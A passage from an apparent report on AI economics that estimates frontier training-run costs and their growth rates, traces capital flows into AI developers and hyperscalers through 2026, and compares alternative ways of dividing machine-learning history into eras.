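The lowest and highest figures both come from Cottier and colleagues, but they measure different things. The $40 million covers the resources that training consumed, while the $800 million is what a newcomer would have needed before starting if it couldn't rent the machines. Fortune (2024) reported the vague figure of "more than" $100 million from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The half-billion estimate comes from *Report on frontier model training*, which relied partly on leaked information that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022.

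Much of the gap between $40 million and $500 million comes from how many experiments are counted. Cottier and colleagues estimated from patchy evidence that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. OpenAI used at least 14% as much compute on smaller versions of GPT-3 as on the final one, while BLOOM's developers used about 63% of the project's total compute on smaller models.

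Company accounts suggest a much larger multiple. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
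| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares imply that total spending was 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. The multiple is higher partly because total spending includes basic research, computer-generated training data and models that the companies never released. Whether to charge these expenses to a particular model is an accounting choice, since the same work can contribute to several models. For example, the failed experiments that led to GPT-4 also helped OpenAI build later models.

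Older estimates can differ by even more. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, while the outside estimate is $35 million. The gap is at least partly because Epoch's figure seems to leave out the self-play games. For AlphaStar, the two figures are $100,000 and $12 million.

### Chips, staff and energy

For the final run alone, Cottier and colleagues estimate that chips made up 44% of the amortised cost on average. The rest of the server took 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

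Staff are a large part of the cost when all of a model's development is counted. The researchers estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from the contributors listed in each paper, typical pay and a guess at how much of their time each person gave. When pay included company shares, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for 2% to 6%. Without the shares, staff accounted for 19% to 33%.

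The staff figures are the weakest part of the study. Gemini's paper lists 941 contributors and GPT-4's lists 284, but for most models the researchers assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the project, with a range from 5% to 80%. Still, the staff share of development cost hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million, so team size and pay together evidently grew about as fast.

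Electricity is cheap compared with chips, but supplying enough of it in one place is difficult. The power needed for frontier training runs grew 2.2-fold a year, reaching about 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the cost of the run.

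### Is the cost growing 2.4-fold or 3.5-fold?

| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Amortised cost, without TPU-trained models | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Purchase of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.0 |

All four rates come from Cottier and colleagues and cover models from 2016 to 2023. Changing the assumed depreciation rate or purchase dates altered individual costs by 4% to 30%, but not the growth rate. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found 3.2-fold growth for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022.

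The 2.4-fold rate fits the slower growth of compute in a wider group of models. Frontier compute across all fields has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If hardware improved 1.38-fold a year per dollar at a fixed number format, and shorter formats added up to 1.26-fold, spending would have to rise by at least

4.2 ÷ (1.38 × 1.26) ≈ 2.4

Epoch AI does not explain how it calculated the later rate of 3.5-fold, but most of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. The data behind the lower rate include the expensive game-playing systems of the 2010s, which raise the early end of the trend line. OpenAI Five cost an estimated $4 million in 2019, while the final run for GPT-2, OpenAI's main language model that year, cost about $4,000. A trend that starts in 2020 and includes only language models is therefore steeper.

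The cost table behind *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) can be used to test this. Epoch AI has extended the table to Grok 4 and still reports 2.4-fold growth a year for all fields together, which is a doubling every nine and a half months rather than the eight in the title. But a straight-line fit to the logarithms of cost for the table's 33 language models from 2020 onward gives about fourfold growth a year, or 3.4-fold without the cheapest and the most expensive of them. The two published rates are therefore compatible, and the higher one better matches the fivefold growth in language-model compute.

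The cost of the most expensive training run rose from $2 million for GPT-3 to $40 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for Grok 4, or about 2.9-fold a year. This is a little slower than the language-model trend.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They took the $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and extended it at 2.4-fold a year:

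$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, above the about $300 million that this line had reached by July 2025. Calculating the cost from rental prices gives the same figure as calculating it from depreciation and power, but this adds little certainty because both methods use the same estimate of 246 million H100-hours. That estimate comes largely from vague public statements by xAI.

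No published estimate of a training run's cost had reached a billion dollars by July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest cost in Epoch AI's database, which was then in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may have cost close to $1 billion to train. Grok 4 cost about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, and at that price the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $920 million. If the price fell as fast as chip performance per dollar rose over the 14 months between the two models, the cost would be about $580 million. The forecast for September 2026 was about $860 million, so it was about right. Both the compute and its price are uncertain enough that the run could have cost more than $1 billion.

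Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected much faster growth. According to Fortune, he suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". His figures were far too high if he meant the amortised cost of a single run, but closer if he meant the purchase price of the hardware. GPT-4's hardware had already cost $800 million, and at 2.5-fold growth a year the hardware price for a frontier run would have passed $1 billion in 2023.

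Companies also had reasons to spend less on their largest runs than they could afford. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they put a great deal of compute into finding better training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said developers want to be sure their algorithms are right before they commit to a long, expensive run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk, because testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a billion-dollar training run would have taken about a tenth of that.

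## Where the capital came from, 2013 to 2026

xAI spent an estimated $490 million on training Grok 4, a small part of the money that goes into AI. News reports put the rest in the hundreds of billions, but their figures measure different things, and adding them together counts many dollars more than once.

### Four measures of spending on AI

Investment in AI companies is what investors and buyers pay for shares in them. Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Most AI capital expenditure comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres. A developer's compute bill is what it pays to use chips, mostly rented ones, and the cost of a training run is the part of that bill spent on producing one model.

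| Measure | Example from 2025 | Amount | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI companies | All companies worldwide | $582 billion | AI projects that Google or Meta pay for from their own profits |
| Capital expenditure | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $359 billion | Running costs such as salaries and electricity |
| Compute bill | OpenAI | $16 billion | Staff and other costs |
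| One training run | Grok 4 | $0.5 billion | Experiments, failed runs and use of the finished model |

Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a developer, the developer pays it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on chips. The same $1 billion then appears in the first three measures, and some of it probably appears in the fourth.

The cloud company usually buys the chips first and recovers the cost over several years of rent, so capital expenditure is much higher than compute bills. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was renting 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which would have cost about $72 billion to build at that price, more than four times OpenAI's compute bill for the year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had much less capacity at the start of the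 year and some of its chips were older and cheaper.

Capital expenditure also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

### Investment in AI companies

The longest series on investment is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses data from the analytics firm Quid. The series adds up acquisitions, minority stakes, public offerings and private investment such as venture capital. The private investment figures cover companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

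| Year | Corporate investment in AI (billions of dollars) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

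Investment fell by $160 billion between 2021 and 2023, and acquisitions account for 58% of the drop:

| Billions of dollars | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 145 | 104 | 345 |
| Acquisitions | 175 | 82 | 214 |
| Minority stakes and public offerings | 40 | 14 | 23 |

The sharp rise in interest rates during 2022 and 2023 most likely caused the slump in investment, because it made borrowing for acquisitions more expensive and reduced what investors would pay for fast-growing companies. Even so, the compute used to train leading language models kept growing about fivefold a year, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 during the slump.

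The series is a poor guide to what developers can spend because it includes acquisitions, in which the buyer pays the company's previous owners rather than the company itself. The $214 billion of acquisitions in 2025 therefore did not directly fund any chip purchases. The series also counts a start-up at least twice if it raises money and is later acquired.

A few very large deals made up much of the 2025 total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March, equal to 12% of the world's private investment in AI that year. Of 5,505 private deals, 28 exceeded $1 billion, compared with 15 the year before. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, received $171 billion, or almost half of the private total.

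The series also leaves out Chinese state funds. It shows $286 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025 and $12 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which seek both profits and progress on state priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $132 billion of private investment recorded for China from 2013 to 2025. Adding the two would reduce the American lead since 2013 from 5.7-fold to 2.4-fold, but this adjusted ratio is rough because the periods don't match and the American figure also leaves out public money.

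### How investment and compute can grow at such different rates

Corporate investment in AI rose fortyfold in 12 years, or about 1.36-fold a year. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, which over 12 years comes to at least 17 million-fold. Both can be true because training runs used almost none of the money at the start:

training compute = investment × (cost of the run ÷ investment) × operations per dollar

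The table applies this to AlexNet and Grok 4. For AlexNet, which dates from 2012, it uses the 2013 investment figure and a rough estimate of $10 for the training cost.

| | AlexNet | Grok 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | $14.6 billion | $582 billion | 40× |
| Cost of the run relative to that investment | 7 in 10 billion | 8 in 10,000 | about 1.2 million× |
| Operations per dollar | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 22× |
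| Training compute | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 1.1 billion× |

On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the growth came from the second row. Even if AlexNet cost $100, the cost of the largest runs would have risen more than 100,000-fold relative to investment. So general enthusiasm for AI companies explains little of the growth in compute. The biggest change was that a few developers became willing to concentrate money on single models.

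The cost of the largest run cannot outgrow investment at this rate indefinitely. If it kept growing 3.5-fold a year and investment 1.36-fold, in about seven and a half years one run would cost as much as the total investment in the series.

### Capital expenditure

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $359 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up from $31 billion a decade earlier, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Their spending grew about 28% a year, but most of the increase is recent. Early in 2026 the four companies planned to spend around $650 billion that year, 81% more than in 2025. By April the expected total for hyperscalers was nearly $700 billion, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

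Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives a higher figure for 2025, nearly $500 billion. It adds Oracle and new finance leases, which let a company use a building or equipment much as if it owned it while paying over several years. Only some companies include such leases in the capital expenditure they announce, so Epoch AI built its totals from standardized entries in their financial filings. By this measure, spending has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. At that rate, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026, though company statements and analysts' forecasts suggested a somewhat lower figure.

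Stanford HAI states that Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, which is almost certainly too high. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to double its capital expenditure to about $180 billion in 2026, according to a headline in The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*, which implies about $90 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI's chart comes from Citi Research and extends to 2026, so the $150 billion figure may be a forecast for that year.

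Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that worldwide capital expenditure on AI, including spending by smaller cloud companies and other buyers, would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output, or 3% of US output.

### From pledges to a public offering

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose backers had pledged $1 billion. It later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, partly as credit for its own cloud service. By early 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

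Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier as well as its investor, and much of the money came back to it as payments from OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI in one year than it had committed to invest between 2019 and early 2023. The payments included a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as charges for computing.

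Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in the company, $5 billion of it up front, according to InterCapital. The same month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, at least four times the new investment.

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, suppliers, customers and competitors (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The three companies need computing capacity for their own AI products and could put those needs first, and they can learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders.

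When a cloud company invests in a developer that then rents its chips, demand is harder to judge because the cloud company's sales rise even if the developer has few customers. This mattered more when developers had little revenue. Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so investors' money can no longer account for most of its spending.

Venture capital firms and other private investors also supplied large sums. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a $300 billion valuation, and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September at a $183 billion valuation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it.

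Debt has become more important as building costs have caught up with the cash hyperscalers earn. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion the next month. Suppliers also finance developers directly. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. In November, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported a larger arrangement with Broadcom.

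Anthropic has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, to depend less on its competitors' clouds. Partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity. It owes $125 billion in rent over five years. These leases are much like debt, because Anthropic has to pay whether or not it needs the chips.

As of 17 November 2026, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $58 billion to $64 billion at those prices. The company itself would sell 97% of the shares, and existing owners would sell the rest. The banks running the sale also had an option to buy up to 124 million more shares, which could bring the total to $74 billion. Even $58 billion is more than all the corporate investment in AI that Stanford HAI counts for 2017.

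### What developers pay for computing

OpenAI's compute bill rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to figures that Stanford HAI took from Epoch AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, then reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the bills grew fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

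Anthropic's prospectus made its finances much easier to follow. The table combines figures from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Forlini and Sacra. The first-quarter values are the nine-month totals minus the figures for the later quarters.

| Anthropic, 2026 (billions of dollars) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
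|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Compute costs rose faster than revenue in the third quarter because Anthropic ran short of capacity. It spent $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill, on short-term contracts that cost much more than its multi-year deals. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before.

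Developers use computing both to create models and to serve customers (inference). The balance depends largely on how many customers they have:

| Company | Period | Research and training | Inference | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
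| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published before going public. Epoch AI based its Anthropic estimate on press reports from late 2025 and calls it somewhat speculative. The categories are also hard to separate, because developers run their models a great deal during research, for example to generate training data.

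Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That is less than $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, so Anthropic's losses came from the cost of building its next models. It could not simply stop building them, because in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research.

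### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same peak speed. The last column compares them with an estimated world total of 16 million in operation.

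| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

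Together the five developers used about 38% of the world's AI computing capacity. The share is uncertain partly because nobody knows how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The 38% estimate assumes that chips take three months to enter service, which means the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used half of them.

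The ownership and use figures overlap. A chip that Amazon owns and rents to Anthropic counts toward Amazon's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use. The hyperscalers also rent many chips to smaller companies or use them for other purposes, such as choosing the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, has since agreed to rent Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had built Colossus, one of the world's largest clusters, to train its own models. By October 2026, Anthropic had signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's capacity through 2029.

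### Can the spending last?

According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers' spending on property and equipment grew about 70% a year from mid-2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment, grew about 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Fitting the trends to slightly different periods moves that date by a quarter either way.

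Oracle was already spending more than it brought in, and Amazon was about to. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. All five companies are still profitable, and increasingly so, but profits are slow to reflect the cost of a building boom because a company pays for chips at once and counts the cost against profit over the years it expects to use them.

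Developers have also made very large spending commitments. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Forlini and Mowshowitz give lower totals, up to $567 billion and roughly $800 billion respectively, both from the first version of the prospectus. Adding the SpaceX deals and the data centre leases to Forlini's figure gives $813 billion, so the two totals may differ because they include different contracts.

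According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and a further $377.7 billion by the end of 2030. The first sum is about equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and the second averages $116 billion a year. To make the later payments while keeping compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $200 billion a year, three times its current rate. Tripling revenue is a modest target for a company that grew twelvefold in the past year, but it would take six years at 20% annual growth.

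Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these contracts commit Anthropic to paying for computing for years but let its customers leave at any time. Anthropic already shows some signs of pressure. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

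OpenAI's position looks weaker. Its operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion, well above its revenue for the year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' description of OpenAI's accounts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) at over $40 billion in August 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year.

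The best evidence that demand justifies the spending is that customers keep paying more and capacity keeps running out. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye. OpenAI's had tripled in a year, and Anthropic's had more than tripled in a quarter. The total mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI does not, but that cannot explain growth of this size within each company. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% during the year, although newer chips normally push it down. If the industry had already built too much, that price should have fallen.

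Anthropic also has more time than its commitments suggest. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, and it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit before the public offering. In an August case study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of funding was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for leading developers.

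A less careful argument for the spending counts revenue from business the cloud providers already have. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's post about capital expenditure calculated that cloud revenue at the three largest providers would reach $585 billion by the end of 2027. With a 35% profit margin and three years to recover the money, this would justify about $615 billion of spending a year. But at the reader's own growth rate of 30%, only about $135 billion of that would be new revenue from which to recover a year's spending. The same method would then justify only about $142 billion.

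OpenAI and Anthropic used less than a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so critics who compare their revenue with all of hyperscalers' capital expenditure, as many do, make the opposite mistake. The remaining capacity also has to pay for itself, but through advertising, other cloud customers and uses that AI developers' revenue does not include.

On current figures, demand is probably real, at least for capacity already in use. The growth rates are much harder to justify. Cash flow that grows 23% a year cannot fund spending that grows 70% for long, so either AI revenue has to make cash flow grow faster or outside investors have to supply a rising share of the money. The move from profits to debt and long contracts would also make spending harder to cut in a downturn. A hyperscaler that pays for data centres from its profits can cut back the following year, but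 Anthropic's existing commitments run until 2045.

The leading developers can keep growing faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world capacity and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. The total may well grow more slowly, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

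Once there is little capacity left to take over, the two companies' computing power could quadruple each year only if the world's total did too. Even with chips getting cheaper, capital expenditure would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

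## Other ways to divide the history, and whether a fourth era has begun

Training compute is only one way to divide the history of machine learning. Writers who divide it by the leading method, the source of the training data or the developers' strategy put the boundaries at other dates. Some of them think a new period began in 2024 or 2025, although training compute was still growing at its earlier rate.

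### Rules against networks

In *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières tell the history of AI as a contest between two schools. The symbolic school wrote rules for machines to follow, and the connectionist school built neural networks that learn from examples. To date when each school led, they collected 65,522 symbolic and 106,278 connectionist publications from the Web of Science database and compared how much of each literature other researchers cited. Connectionist work led in the 1940s and 1950s, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work led again from the mid-1990s.

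In their account, the schools differ in where a machine gets its picture of the world and its goal. Designers of symbolic programs write both into the program, often by inventing a simplified world of blocks or board games, while designers of neural networks build in almost nothing and have the program learn both from many examples.

This history shows who had the computers, which the compute record does not. Between 1964 and 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from ARPA and the US Air Force, along with access to rare large machines. Neural-network research lost its funding after Minsky and Papert's critique and continued mostly outside AI. The best-equipped laboratories therefore had little interest in big training runs.

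Like the compute eras, Cardon and colleagues' history has a turning point at 2010, when deep networks began to displace older methods in one field after another. But in their citation data, neural networks overtook symbolic AI about 15 years earlier, and training compute did not start growing faster then. Researchers can evidently change methods without using more compute for each run. The search terms behind the citation data include neither support vector machines nor hidden Markov models, so the comparison misses the years when many researchers preferred statistical methods that belonged to neither school.

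### Where the training data comes from

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent history by what systems learn from. David Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. Both specialize in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

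In their era of simulation, programs learned this way inside games and other simulators with clear rewards. In the era of human data, developers trained language models on text that people had written. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* places AlphaGo in the era of simulation and GPT-3 at the start of the era of human data. In the coming era of experience, AI agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions in the world.

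The argument for a new era is that human data is running out. Silver and Sutton think developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the sources of it that are good enough to improve a strong model. A program that generates its own data is not limited by the supply of human data. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and produced a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

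This scheme explains why the largest training runs switched from games to language around 2020, which a count of operations can't explain. Reinforcement learning had worked only on closed problems with precisely defined rewards, while models trained on text could do many more things. However, Silver and Sutton's chart of the eras is only a sketch. Its vertical axis suggests how much of the field's effort and computation went into reinforcement learning, but it isn't based on measurements.

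They also set demanding conditions for the era of experience. They expect agents to keep learning for months or years and to be rewarded according to real-world outcomes, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. A language model that practises on mathematics problems with known answers is still solving closed problems with precise rewards, so by these standards it has as much in common with the era of simulation as with the era of experience.

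### Research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, divides the history by how developers made progress. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many ideas. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when they scaled up one method, the initial training of a network on a huge body of text. He expected the field to return to research, "just with big computers".

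Sutskever argued that scaling suited companies as a low-risk investment, because spending on more data and chips would certainly produce a better model, while research might produce nothing. His argument fits the evidence on scaling laws and explains why so many companies were training similar models after GPT-3.

The names of his ages can mislead readers about how fast compute grew. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year during the age of research. For the largest language models, growth slowed in about June 2020, as the age of scaling began. Research also continued during the age of scaling. In 2024, final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

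Sutskever has a stake in the new age, because he describes his own company, Safe Superintelligence, as part of it. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements but thinks something important will still be missing. Developers did not stop scaling in 2025, since the largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's, came in 2026.

| Yardstick | 2010–2012 | Late 2015 | 2020 | 2024–2025 |
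|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Growth speeds up | Large models may form a separate trend | No general break | No break |
| Leading school (Cardon and colleagues) | Neural networks spread from field to field | – | Published earlier | Published earlier |
| Source of data (Silver and Sutton) | – | – | Human data replaces simulation | Experience begins |
| Strategy (Sutskever) | Research | – | Scaling | Research again |

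None of the other schemes places a boundary in 2015, the least certain date in the compute history. Two place one in 2020, when GPT-3 showed that a single model could do many tasks.

### What would count as a fourth era

A new era could show up in inputs, methods or results. A break in inputs would be a lasting change in how fast training compute grows, too large to be explained by errors in the estimates. A break in methods would mean that most leading developers had begun training their models differently. A break in results would be a change in how fast models improve on a fixed measure.

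Between 2010 and 2015, training compute began to grow faster, researchers moved to deep networks on graphics cards, and error rates in the ImageNet contest fell sharply. The mid-1990s change that Cardon and colleagues found was only in methods.

### Reasoning models and where the compute goes

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Its training starts with pretraining, the usual pass through a huge body of text. Then the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program grades each solution, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to good grades.

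This practice takes a lot of compute. At two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it,

compute per problem ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens per attempt × attempts

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each problem and writes 20,000 tokens each time:

8 × 10¹¹ × 20,000 × 64 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A million such problems take 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the 1.2 × 10²⁴ needed to pretrain the same model on two trillion tokens. Yet the model learns far less per token from practice, because it gets only 64 grades for the 1.28 million tokens it writes on each problem. In pretraining it can compare its prediction with the right answer at every token.

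Sutskever told Patel that, according to posts on Twitter, companies already used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He suggested that developers could waste less of that compute by using a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A model with a good value function could likewise learn from a mistake before the attempt is finished and graded.

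Reasoning models also need more compute after training, because their answers are longer. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and a 20,000-token answer takes 40 times as much. Hardware and software for this kind of work have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

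Training compute excludes inference but should include reinforcement learning. An outsider who knows only a model's size and how much text it was trained on will calculate the pretraining compute and leave out the reinforcement learning. Similarly, the current entry for AlphaGo Zero seems to omit its self-play games.

Such omissions could not hide a new era in training compute. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining and the record left all of it out, the true total would be twice the recorded one. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, compute doubles in about five months.

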